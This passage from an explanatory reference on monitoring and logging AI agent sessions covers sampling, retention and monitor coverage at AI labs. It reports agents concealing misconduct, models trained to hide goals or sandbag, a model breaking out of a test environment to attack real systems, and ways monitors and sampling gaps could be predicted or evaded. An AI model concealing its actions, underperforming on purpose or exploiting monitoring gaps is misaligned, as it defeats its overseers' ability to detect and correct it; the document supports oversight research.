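So B, the worse option, can win only if the evaluator overrates it relative to A by at least as much as it is worse. If A is worth 10 and is rated 10, while B is worth 7 and is rated 11, B wins because it is overrated by 4 and worse by only 3. A company that trains or chooses agents by their last segments will tend to favour agents whose endings make them look better than they are, and a larger share of its bad sessions will then end cleanly.

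Li and colleagues respond by training the agent against a monitor that reads the whole session, with a separate verifier to check the monitor's claims. In a role-playing test with small models, this outperformed the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception. The method requires a record of the early steps. *The Troy Moment* (2026) likewise recommends that evaluators reconstruct how an agent went from evidence to action, to distinguish reliable compliance from "trajectories that merely happen to terminate safely".

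### Experiments with only the end of a record

A brief search found no published experiment comparing monitors given only the last segment of long agent sessions with monitors given full transcripts. The closest is *trajectory-judge*, whose end-only judge received less than a last segment.

In that test, a scripted customer-support agent handled refund requests correctly in about six steps. Software then made faulty copies of these runs by changing one thing in each, such as skipping the eligibility check before a refund. In four of the six types of fault, the final reply stayed the same. A judge that read only the customer's request and the reply still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type.

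The judge flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so these flags don't show that it detected the faults. It tended to flag some kinds of request whether or not anything had gone wrong. When the same model received the full run and an instruction to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. Anyone who tests an end-only monitor on bad sessions alone could wrongly conclude that it detects faults outside the part it reads.

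The judge did better when the fault appeared in the reply. It flagged every run in which the agent stopped early and sent a holding message, and 50% of those in which the agent added an invented promise. In both comparisons, it also flagged 34% of the matching correct runs.

The test may understate what the end of a real session can reveal. In some faulty runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount but the reply still gave the right one, because the software had left the original reply in place. When a real agent handled the same kind of request, in all 20 replies it stated the amount it had actually refunded, so a careful reader might have noticed a wrong amount.

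To settle the question, an experiment would have to let the agent continue after the misconduct. Researchers could run a long task up to a point where a rule can be broken, then split the session into two branches. In one they would insert an improper step, such as a query with someone else's credentials, and in the other a proper step that obtains the same information. The agent would then finish the task in both. The same monitor would judge each branch from:

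- the full transcript
- the last 40 steps
- the last 40 steps and the whole of the final request
- the last 40 steps and the final state of the files
- the last 40 steps and the agent's answers to a fixed set of questions

The researchers should include some improper steps that leave a lasting change and some that do not. They should also vary whether the agent reverses the change, whether a subagent takes the improper step, and whether compaction occurs between that step and the end of the session. With 200 pairs for each kind of misconduct, a catch rate of about 30% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. If each session had 400 steps, reading the 400 full transcripts for one kind of misconduct would cost $2,400 at the illustrative price given earlier, and reading only the last 40 steps of each would cost $240.

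After breaking a rule on its own, an agent might act differently than it would after an inserted step, for instance by hiding what it did. The researchers should therefore add sessions in which the misconduct arose naturally, even if there are too few for precise estimates.

### Whether agents admit what they did

A company can try to train its agents to admit misconduct, though it can't make a past query leave more traces. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025) does this by rewarding a model's confession separately from its work. Under a single reward for success, a model could lose points for honestly admitting failure.

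Li and colleagues object that such training depends on models recognising and disclosing their own defects. If the agent in the example mistook the colleague's credentials for the project's, it would not know it had anything to confess, even if training had made it honest.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models tell the truth in five settings where they tend to lie. In one, the researchers had trained a model to follow secret instructions and deny having any. In another, a model with a hidden goal had learned not to reveal it. On average, the models were honest 27% of the time. Training them on general examples of honesty raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised it to 65%.

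The averages combine very different results. The best method reached about 80% or more in three settings, including the one with secret instructions. For the model with the hidden goal, honesty training achieved only 36% and prompting alone 10%. An agent that had learned to hide its conduct might respond more like this model.

Wang and colleagues also asked models to identify lies. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen truthful answer (0.5 is chance). Models that judged their own statements scored 0.82, and honesty training and prompting raised this to 0.88. Quoting the earlier conversation to the model in a separate request worked better than asking a follow-up question in the same conversation. A company that keeps only the last segment of a session can't quote the earlier steps, so it can only use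 the less effective follow-up question.

Models also produce false admissions. In one setting, Wang and colleagues trained a model to do worse at mathematics unless a password was present, then let it write the user's next message. These messages contained an acknowledgment of error after 77% of the model's incorrect solutions, but also after 40% of its correct ones. At those rates, an admission multiplies the odds of a real error by only about 1.9 (0.77 / 0.40). If one session in 1,000 is bad, such an admission would raise the chance that a session is bad to about one in 520. An admission is much more useful if it includes details to check, such as the account and the time of the query, because an investigator can compare them with the database's log.

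These were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models, now old, and none of the five settings involved a long agent session. It is also unclear whether models trained to lie are good test cases. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that many of these models do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier results on lie detection hard to interpret. In an accompanying post of the same name, they describe a survey of seven families of such models, most of which did poorly on this test. A model that has come to believe a false statement is mistaken rather than lying, and honesty training is unlikely to correct it.

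Even a reliable measurement may not apply to the next version of a model. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding correct solutions but not admissions of failure. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

Very small differences in training were enough to cause this. Changing only how the computer split up its calculations, which affects rounding, produced admission rates from 19% to 85%. In the original 20 runs, the model falsely claimed success in between 9% and 28% of its failures. It either admitted the other failures or did not mention them. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, falsely claimed success in 2% to 59% of its failures across 19 runs.

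Penalising a model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts made its admissions of failure more consistent, although the 1.5-billion-parameter models then solved fewer puzzles. Telling the model that its answer was wrong did not make it report failures more consistently, but writing the first few words of the report for it had a larger effect. The models tested are far smaller than the ones companies deploy as agents, whose admissions may vary by a different amount. A company that relies on admissions should still measure them again after every round of training.

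Anthropic has also developed *introspection adapters*, which train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. They could reveal that an agent tends to use other people's credentials, but not whether it did so at step 124.

### METR's catalogue of incidents

Outside such experiments, agents have often concealed what they did. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and did something to avoid detection or conceal its actions. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The 25 cases cover every form of concealment, not just false final reports.

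None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of these incidents. That depends on having the full transcript, because a company that keeps only the last segment may delete the evidence these agents left behind.

The catalogue is not a representative sample. METR chose 18 cases from its own evaluations as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, mainly Anthropic's reports on its models, and companies shared two anonymously. METR excludes tests designed to provoke misconduct, and it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report. The missing cases would include any in which agents successfully concealed their conduct.

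### The cockpit voice recorder

Aviation has decades of experience with cockpit voice recorders, which keep only the end of a recording. They capture the pilots' conversation and other sounds, and record over the oldest material when their memory is full. According to the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the US aviation regulator, recorders held 30 minutes in 1966, and the minimum later became two hours.

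Keeping only the end of a recording works well for a crash, because the recorder stops when the aircraft loses power and the recording covers the two hours before the accident. An agent's last segment works the same way if the misconduct ends the session. If a monitor had stopped the agent at step 125, the last 40 steps would run from step 86 to step 125 and include everything of interest. The session would have to end by step 159 for the last 40 steps to include all of steps 120 to 125.

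A cockpit voice recorder is much less useful when the flight continues or the power stays on. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 on Alaska Airlines flight 1282, and the crew made an emergency landing. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said nobody had pulled the recorder's circuit breaker. A maintenance team went to retrieve the recorder at about the two-hour mark, but the recording was already gone, as Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024) reports. Homendy later said that without the audio, investigators could not fully understand the challenges the crew had faced (Associated Press, 2024).

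An earlier case had led the NTSB to ask for longer recordings. In July 2017, an Air Canada aircraft approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and passed over two aircraft on the ground before climbing away. The recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach before airline officials learned how serious the event was. According to the FAA, the NTSB still identified several serious safety issues, but it had no direct evidence of how the pilots made their decisions or what they perceived. Similarly, an investigator with a database log and no transcript can establish what the agent did but not why.

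The NTSB listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the relevant sounds, and at least 14 more after that. The FAA's rule of February 2026 raises the minimum recording time to 25 hours for newly built aircraft. For most airliners, it applies to those built since May 2025, under a law Congress passed in 2024. The NTSB had wanted many existing aircraft to have 25-hour recorders too. The FAA puts the extra cost at no more than $5,209 per recorder, and $69.7 million in total over 20 years.

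Going from two hours to 25 is a 12.5-fold increase, which would extend a 40-step segment to 500 steps. That would cover the whole example session but not a session with thousands of actions. With a fixed limit, an agent that takes 40 harmless steps after a bad one also pushes the bad step out of a 40-step record, whether or not it was trying to. This weakness matters more for agents than for pilots, and any user who knows the limit can have an agent exploit it deliberately.

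## Keeping or reading only part of the activity

If a company keeps only the last 40 steps of every session, anyone who knows the rule can predict what will be kept. The company could instead keep some sessions whole and drop others, or keep only particular steps. It could also store everything and have a monitor read only part of it. The same formulas apply to keeping and to reading, but a session that was stored and not read can still be read later.

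Software can keep *random whole sessions* or *random steps* from every session. It can keep only *high-impact actions*, such as deletions, payments and changes to permissions, identified from a list written beforehand. It can keep only *flagged sessions*, which a monitor scored above its threshold. Or it can hold every session in temporary storage and decide whether to keep it after it ends. Engineers call this last method *tail-based sampling* in distributed tracing, which follows a single request through the programs that handle it.

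The table shows how far each method can answer the four questions from the beginning of this reference.

| What the company keeps | Did something improper happen? | What exactly did the agent do? | Was it deliberate? | Can we show that nothing improper happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random whole sessions | Yes, in the sampled sessions | Yes, in the sampled sessions | As far as a full log allows | For the sampled sessions; for the rest, only a limit on how common misconduct is |
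| Random steps | Only if a kept step is incriminating by itself | No | Rarely | No |
| High-impact actions | Yes, if the action is on the list | Partly, without what led up to it | Rarely | Only that no listed action happened |
| Flagged sessions | Yes, if the monitor recognised it | Yes, in the flagged sessions | As far as a full log allows | No |
| Sessions chosen after they end | Yes, if the rule selects the session | Yes, in the kept sessions | As far as a full log allows | No, unless the rule also keeps a random sample |

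### Random whole sessions

Suppose that *k* sessions are bad and that the software selects each session independently with probability *p*. Each bad session escapes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of selecting at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If three sessions are bad and the company randomly selects 0.2% of all sessions, it has about a 0.6% chance of selecting at least one bad session. If it selects 1%, the chance is about 3%. The company would have to select about 63% of all sessions to have a 95% chance.

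| Bad sessions | Chance at *p* = 0.02% | At 0.2% | At 1% | At 5% | At 25% | Rate needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 3% | 14% | 58% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 40% | 94% | 26% |
| 100 | 2% | 18% | 63% | 99% | almost 100% | 3% |

A small sample can therefore reveal a common fault but will probably miss a rare one. The figures also assume that the monitor recognises every bad session it reads. If its true-positive rate is *t*, then *p* × *t* replaces *p*. With *t* = 80%, a 95% chance of catching at least one of three bad sessions requires reading 79% of all sessions.

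A random sample also lets the company estimate how many of the sessions outside it are bad. If *n* randomly chosen sessions contain no bad ones, the company can be 95% confident that the overall share of bad sessions is below about 3/*n*. For a clean sample of 1,000 sessions out of 100,000, that limit is 0.3%, or 300 bad sessions. If 100 of the 100,000 sessions were bad, a sample of this size would include none of them 37% of the time.

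Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, argues that a misaligned model would probably act more than once. Suppose the model has *n* good opportunities and acts on each independently with probability *r*. The chance that it acts exactly once is *n* × *r* × (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻¹. This is highest when *r* = 1/*n*, where it is about 37% for large *n*. So for large *n*, the chance that the model never acts or acts at least twice is at least about 63%.

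The 63% includes cases in which the model never acts, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. When *r* = 1/*n* and *n* is large, the model acts only once in 58% of the cases in which it acts at all. A second act also helps little when few sessions are sampled. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance of selecting at least one of two bad sessions is 0.4%.

Whatever the sampling rate, the software should keep or discard the transcripts of a session and its subagents together. If it sampled each transcript separately at 5%, it would keep both the main transcript and a particular subagent's transcript in only one of every 400 sessions on average. Instead, it can calculate a code from the main session's identifier and a secret key, and keep all the transcripts of any session whose code falls in the lowest 5% of possible values. Without the key, an agent can't work out whether it is in the sample.

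### Random steps

Sampling 5% of steps keeps about 20 of the 400 steps in the example session. The chance of keeping at least one of the five bad steps, 120 to 124, is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Even then, the reader may lack the context needed to judge a step, as may a monitor that scores each step alone. Step 124 looks improper only to a reader who has also seen step 120, and the software keeps both steps in only one of every 400 sessions. Random steps are better suited to estimating overall rates, such as how often agents delete files or what share of their commands fail.

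Sampling whole requests gives a very different result, because each request includes the earlier text of the session. In the example, 76 requests repeat the query before the harness compacts the conversation, and a 5% sample includes at least one of them 98% of the time. But the sampled requests would contain about 10 million tokens per session, five times as many as the transcript. At the illustrative price used earlier, reading them would cost $30, compared with $6 for the whole transcript.

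A monitor can also miss an event that is included in the request it reads. Anthropic tested its monitor on 20 difficult attack transcripts, three times each, and it flagged 87%. That fell to 63% with 200,000 tokens of harmless text before the attack, and to 32% with another 200,000 after it. Anthropic notes that this last test is less like its own practice, in which the monitor runs many times during a session and so has several chances to detect an attack before much text accumulates after it.

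### High-impact actions only

A company can keep or read every action of a few dangerous kinds and ignore most of the rest. It then can't miss a rare action of those kinds by chance. For example, if those kinds include database deletions and the database reports every deletion, the company can show that no agent deleted a database last month.

Whoever writes the list has to anticipate the misconduct. In the 400-step session, a list of actions that change or delete something would include the deletion at step 125 but not the query at step 124, which only read data. A list that included every use of credentials from outside the project would work much better. A rule to keep the user's instructions and the ten steps before each listed action would also work much better, although an agent could still have prepared the action more than ten steps earlier.

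Anthropic's monitoring also focuses on steps that use tools. thezvi objects that a model could plan something, or try to persuade a user, in a step without a tool call. He thinks a company should never leave a category of activity that an agent can treat as safe from review, and suggests giving every output a small random chance of being reviewed. A very small chance offers limited protection, because at 0.02%, reviewers would have a 95% chance of reading at least one bad output only after about 15,000 had been produced.

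### The bias of keeping only flagged sessions

Keeping only flagged sessions saves space and leaves less private text in storage, but it prevents the company from finding out what its monitor missed.

In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 sessions were bad, and the monitor had a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The company keeps 80 bad sessions and 999 good ones, then deletes the rest, including 20 bad sessions. If instead 200 sessions were bad and the monitor caught only 40% of them, the company would again keep 80 bad sessions and about 1,000 good ones. Its files would look much the same, even though it would have deleted 120 bad sessions instead of 20.

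A company that keeps only the sessions its monitor flagged can work out what share of the flags were correct. If it also kept a count of all sessions, it can estimate the false-positive rate, because nearly all sessions are good. It can't estimate the true-positive rate, because it knows how many bad sessions the monitor caught but not how many it missed. Buying a better monitor a year later won't help, since the new monitor could examine only sessions that the old one had flagged.

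The remedy is to keep a random sample of unflagged sessions beside the flagged ones. Let *F* be the number of bad sessions among the flagged ones, *q* the share of unflagged sessions that the company keeps, and *m* the number of bad sessions that careful readers find in that sample. Each of these stands for 1/*q* sessions, so

estimated true-positive rate = *F* / (*F* + *m*/*q*)

With *q* = 25%, the sample would contain about five of the 20 missed sessions. Finding five gives an estimate of 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%, which is correct. But the sample could easily contain three or seven instead, giving estimates of 87% or 74%. With *q* = 5%, the sample would contain no missed sessions 36% of the time, and the company might conclude that its monitor was perfect.

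At the earlier illustrative prices, storing the 25% sample for a year would cost about $47, while having a monitor read it once would cost about $148,000. It makes sense, then, to store a large sample, read part of it and return to the rest if the first results look bad. Running the same monitor again wouldn't be enough, because it would probably miss the same sessions.

A company can also keep more of the sessions that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 5,000 such sessions contain 15 of the 20 missed ones, and the company keeps half of these 5,000 and 2% of the other unflagged sessions. It then stores fewer sessions than it would with a flat 5% sample, but finds between seven and eight of the missed ones on average instead of one. The estimate of the total improves much less, as its standard error falls only from 19 sessions to 16. Each bad session found in the 2% group counts as 50,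 so finding even one can change the estimate a great deal.

In April, Anthropic described a check of this kind on the models that monitor its training runs and score its behavioural tests. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, and chose a substantial minority of them by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on the models' scores. They did not find many important misses. This is useful evidence that the models were not ignoring obvious misconduct, but Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts were read or how many misses were found, so outsiders can't put an upper limit on the miss rate.

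### Deciding after the session ends

If software decides at the start of a session whether to keep it, the decision can't depend on what the agent does. Tail-based sampling postpones the decision until the session ends. The software stores each step as it happens, then applies a rule, such as keeping every session in which a command failed or a person rejected an action, and deletes the rest.

Keeping whole sessions that match a rule preserves the context that a list of high-impact actions loses. If the rule selects sessions in which the agent opened a file outside its project, the file access at step 120 causes the software to keep all 400 steps. But a rule borrowed from ordinary software, where engineers mostly look for errors and delays, would discard the session because the bad steps produced no errors. The rule should therefore cover signs of misconduct as well as failure, and the software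 should keep a random sample of the other sessions so that the company can measure what the rule misses.

Temporarily storing a week of new text would cost the company with 10,000 sessions a day only about $11 a month at the earlier price. A greater danger is that some sessions never end properly, as in the Hugging Face attack, so the software should keep the records of unfinished sessions.

### How much of its internal activity Anthropic reads

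Anthropic combines several of these methods in its offline monitoring. One monitor reads only the model's outputs, including its reasoning. Another also reads the prompt, and so has the instructions and earlier steps that the prompt contains. thezvi reproduces these rates from the August 2026 Risk Report, which apply to most internal users:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
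|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from the most common agent harnesses | Output only | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Traffic from the most common coding harnesses in which a tool call might have a significant effect | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | A further 0.02%, not consistently |
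| Anything that the output-only monitor flags | Prompt and output | All |

These rates describe how much of the activity is read. According to the Risk Report, Anthropic does not monitor some non-coding use at all, but it still logs most of that traffic. In April, Anthropic said that it logged every session from reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and most sessions from evaluations, although its offline monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations. Anthropic was later able to search 141,006 evaluation runs because it had kept those logs.

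The 25% sampling rate can cover more than 25% of the activity, since each sampled prompt can include many earlier steps. If a session has ten eligible requests, the chance that the monitor reads none of them is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. According to ai.rud.is, roughly half of the tokens from agent harnesses reach this monitor at some point. The monitor is most likely to miss short sessions and, in longer sessions, the steps after the last sampled request.

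The output-only monitor reads everything from the common harnesses but does not see the user's instructions. In the example session, it would depend heavily on what the agent wrote about the credentials. Anthropic reported in April that the monitor flagged 72% of invented single outputs containing misaligned reasoning. It sometimes missed cases where the model considered a bad action and then rejected it.

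According to ai.rud.is, all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher rating for misalignment risk occurred in traffic sampled at a much lower rate, 0.2%. This is a commentator's reading, and some of the incidents took place in tests by outside organisations, whose traffic may not fit neatly into the table. Anthropic's post of 31 August is less specific but also suggests limited coverage. It says that the company's security work had overlooked evaluations, and that, except for some high-risk evaluations, the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

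If the 0.2% rate applied to whole sessions, the monitor would have the 0.6% chance calculated earlier of reading at least one of three bad sessions. If the rate applied separately to each request, the monitor would have an 18% chance of reading at least one request from a session with 100 eligible requests, but that request might come before the misconduct.

Both calculations treat the gaps as random, but an agent could predict some of them. Anthropic acknowledges this and says there are also some simple ways to disable its monitoring. It argues that Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit these weaknesses, because the model did not name them when asked to guess the most important ones. That is reasonable evidence about a model without inside information, but it would be weaker for a model that had read the monitoring code. An agent that always worked through a lightly sampled harness would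 also be sampled at a rate of only 0.2%, however high the average rate was.

### From a flag to a human reviewer

Even when a monitor reads everything, a person may not learn of a bad session. At Anthropic, a further stage removes common false alarms and summarises what remains, and researchers then review about 50 sessions a week by hand. In April, Anthropic reported that this stage discarded 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts and outputs. When the company mixed five test attacks into a day's traffic, four survived. With only five attacks, the true survival rate could plausibly be between about 28% and 99%.

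In two real incidents, Mythos Preview mass-deleted jobs on a computing cluster, apparently by accident. The monitor flagged both, but the later filters did not pass them on to researchers. Anthropic thinks the filters focused too heavily on the most dangerous kinds of conduct. According to thezvi, the later stage in the August report cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also lost most of the true positives.

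The earlier calculation multiplied the share of sessions read by the share of bad ones flagged. The filters add a third factor, the survival rate. With invented values of 90% for flagging and 80% for survival, a bad session has a 72% chance of being caught if every session in its category is read, and a 0.14% chance if only 0.2% are.

### OpenAI's coverage of coding agents

OpenAI reports that it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that the remainder comes mainly from bespoke or local setups. Its monitor receives everything the agent saw and did, including tool calls and reasoning, and more serious cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes. This is broader than Anthropic's published coverage of coding agents, because Anthropic's monitor reads the full prompt for only some requests.

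With tens of millions of coding sessions in five months, the remaining 0.1% would still amount to tens of thousands of sessions. They are also not a random sample. An employee who builds a local setup may have given the agent unusual tools or permissions, and misconduct could be more common in these sessions.

The figure also covers only coding traffic, so it did not reveal the unmonitored cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's cyber incidents also arose in evaluations, and an outsider could have inferred little about the risk of the attack or these incidents from a high figure for everyday coding.

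### What GovAI wants companies to report

GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of offline monitoring from what the two companies publish. It knows of no other company that has published anything on the subject. It makes five recommendations:

1. Report the share of model outputs that a monitor reads, separately for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks, meaning transcripts written to contain harmful actions, that the whole system sends to human review.
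3. Report how many of those attacks the reviewers then escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble the attacks that a real misaligned agent might attempt.

Separate coverage figures would have exposed the gap in evaluations. Anthropic gives sampling rates but not the volume of traffic in each category, so a reader can't calculate how many sessions went unread. The test with five attacks is a small version of what GovAI asks for in its second recommendation. Anthropic says it has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations after human review catch misaligned behaviour.

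Speed matters because a long-running agent keeps working while its flag waits in a queue. If a step takes a minute, a 30-minute delay allows 30 more steps and a week's delay allows about 10,000. At OpenAI, serious cases go to a reviewer within 30 minutes. Besides that time, GovAI's measure would include any delay before the monitor ran and the time the reviewer took to recognise the attack.

Anthropic's April results show why realistic attacks matter when testing a monitor. Its monitor flagged every transcript in a synthetic set showing dangerous or scheming behaviour. A METR staff member then spent three weeks devising ways to evade the system, and the monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the best method. If a company reported only the 100% figure, readers would not know how much worse the monitor could perform against an informed attacker.

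None of GovAI's five measures would count misconduct in real traffic that the monitor did not flag. A company could help fill this gap by publishing how many unflagged sessions it sampled at random, how it checked them and in how many it found misconduct. Outsiders could then estimate an upper limit on how much misconduct the monitor misses, without having to trust that the company had invented the right attacks to test it.

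## How long records are kept, and what later searches have found

A session that no monitor flagged can still come to light months later, when someone searches old transcripts or an outsider reports a break-in. By then the company may have deleted the record. Let D be the delay between an event and its discovery, and R the retention period. Investigators can reconstruct the event from its record only if D is shorter than R. Among the events that someone eventually discovers,

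share that stays reconstructable = P(D < R)

Suppose the average delay is 90 days and an undiscovered event has the same chance of being discovered each day. The share is then 1 − e^(−R/90). Keeping records for 30 days preserves those of 28% of events until they are discovered, 180 days preserves 86% and a year preserves 98%. To reach 95%, a company needs to keep records for about 270 days, three times the average delay. For the company with 10,000 sessions a day, going from 30 days to a year means storing another 26.8 terabytes of text, which costs about $540 a month at the earlier illustrative price.

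For retention purposes, an event counts as discovered on the day someone stops its records from being deleted. If an employee notices something odd but nobody saves the transcript, the retention period keeps running. Each record also has its own retention period. If a company keeps transcripts for a year but an outside partner deletes its network logs after two weeks, investigators have only those two weeks to compare them.

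A company that deletes records too early will also find it hard to learn that it does. Under a 30-day rule, almost every incident it manages to reconstruct will be one discovered within 30 days, so 30 days will seem long enough.

Regular searches shorten the delay, but the retention period has to be at least as long as the gap between them. If a company searches all its stored sessions every 90 days and keeps each one for 30, then by each search it has already deleted two-thirds of the sessions recorded since the last one.

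### Anthropic's search of old evaluations

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar conduct in its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The models had been told to break into fictional targets but broke into the systems of three real organisations.

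The earliest incidents happened in April, so they went undiscovered for 85 to 114 days. Under a 30-day rule, Anthropic would have deleted those transcripts by the end of May, more than seven weeks before the search began. A search on 24 July would have covered only sessions from 24 June onward. Casar places the incident with Anthropic's internal research model in June, so that transcript would have survived only if the session took place in the last week of the month.

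Anthropic managed to reach two of the three victim organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so they had no reason to look for the traces their logs may have contained. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour, but Anthropic identified the incident only when it reviewed its own transcripts.

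In August, staff found the fourth incident among transcripts that the first search had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Even a six-month retention rule would have deleted that transcript by the end of July.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic says the simple search for internet addresses selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

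The result is reassuring about break-ins that left an internet address in the transcript, but it is weaker evidence that the search missed few of them. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find four out of four about 5% of the time. The search's designers also knew what the four incidents looked like, so finding them again was an easier test than finding a new one. The search did not cover misconduct that did not involve the internet.

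In a separate review, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. It reports that models had used various configuration mistakes but had not broken out of its own sandboxes to reach external resources. None of these cases compromised a system outside the sandbox. The evaluations were not designed to measure this, but Anthropic could check for it later because it had stored the transcripts.

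### A changed explanation

Anthropic also used the transcripts to interpret the incidents. In its July post, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that the internet they could reach was part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

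Much of the new evidence came from the Mythos 5 session, which had about 1,880 actions. Researchers showed the session's tool results, one at a time and without the earlier conversation, to new instances of the same model, which classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the session itself, the model had clearly treated results as such signs in only three cases. It could recognise the evidence, but the rest of its context seems to have biased its interpretation.

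The researchers also restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript, after changing what it had just read. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention that it might be, but did not significantly change its behaviour. Telling it outright that a host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came last in its context, but only 40% when three more turns followed.

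These experiments require the full text that the model received, in its original order. If Anthropic had kept only a summary such as "published a package, believing the environment to be simulated", the record would have contained the explanation that the company later revised, but not the evidence against it.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the upload, the model acknowledged that they might in as many as 88% of its answers. That share later fell almost to zero, then jumped to about 40% just after the harness compacted the conversation for the second time. An agent's answer about its own conduct can therefore depend heavily on when it is asked. An investigator with the full transcript can go back to the point where the agent acted and ask the question there, even long after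 the session has ended.

Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when the question included a promise that the answer would stay private.

A later search can miss actions it should flag if it relies on the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic ran part of its offline monitoring pipeline on the incident transcripts, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The monitor did catch the internal research model's incident, but probably only because that model had identified the harm and written about it. Later searches should therefore run the monitor on each session both with and without the reasoning, which is easy if the log stores reasoning in a separate field.

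Anthropic also searched old training records for the same kind of biased reasoning, which it had not been tracking closely before the incidents. A classifier found mild forms in 1.7% to 4.1% of training episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training, and the rate did not rise as training went on. This counts against the idea that training was steadily rewarding the behaviour, although Anthropic did not find a definite cause. The company could not have tested this idea if it had kept only each episode's final score.

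### A question about evidence other than transcripts

In a letter of 10 August, Casar and other members of Congress asked Anthropic about evidence other than transcripts. Casar explained in his follow-up of 2 September that he wanted the company to rule out that a model had reasoned its way past its own correct conclusion. In its reply of 24 August, which Casar quotes, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 had recognised that publishing the package would be a real attack if the environment were real, and had then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Anthropic also mentioned follow-up experiments but, Casar complained, did not share their results.

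He also asked again whether anyone had collected network logs of the evaluation environments and who was responsible for reviewing them, which he said the company had not addressed. Anthropic's July post says that both the company and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. This suggests that some network logs existed, but doesn't show what they contained or how long anyone kept them. Irregular may have part of the answer. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that one partner built all four evaluations, and treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations.

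The September assessment supplied many of the experimental results. It also examined the model's activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. This examination weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. Anthropic cautions that one of the two tools it used can produce made-up explanations and that the other only scores single words.

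This evidence is different from the model's own account, but it does not replace a transcript. To recalculate the activations after a session, researchers have to run the same model on the same text, so they need to have kept both.

A network log would not depend on anything the model wrote. It could have shown a supposedly isolated test connecting to public addresses in April, and a simple program could have raised an alarm that day. The network logs are therefore needed to answer Casar's question about who could have noticed earlier, but his question about belief depends on the transcript and the experiments.

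### Eleven months of contractor traffic

Anthropic's longest known monitoring gap involved people rather than agents, but it shows how much a later search can recover. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

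The faulty setting had also stopped the log of alerts, and according to ai.rud.is, the company did not notice for eleven months. Claude Sonnet 5 later flagged 1,197 exchanges in the stored text, or about one in 111,000, according to Clubic.

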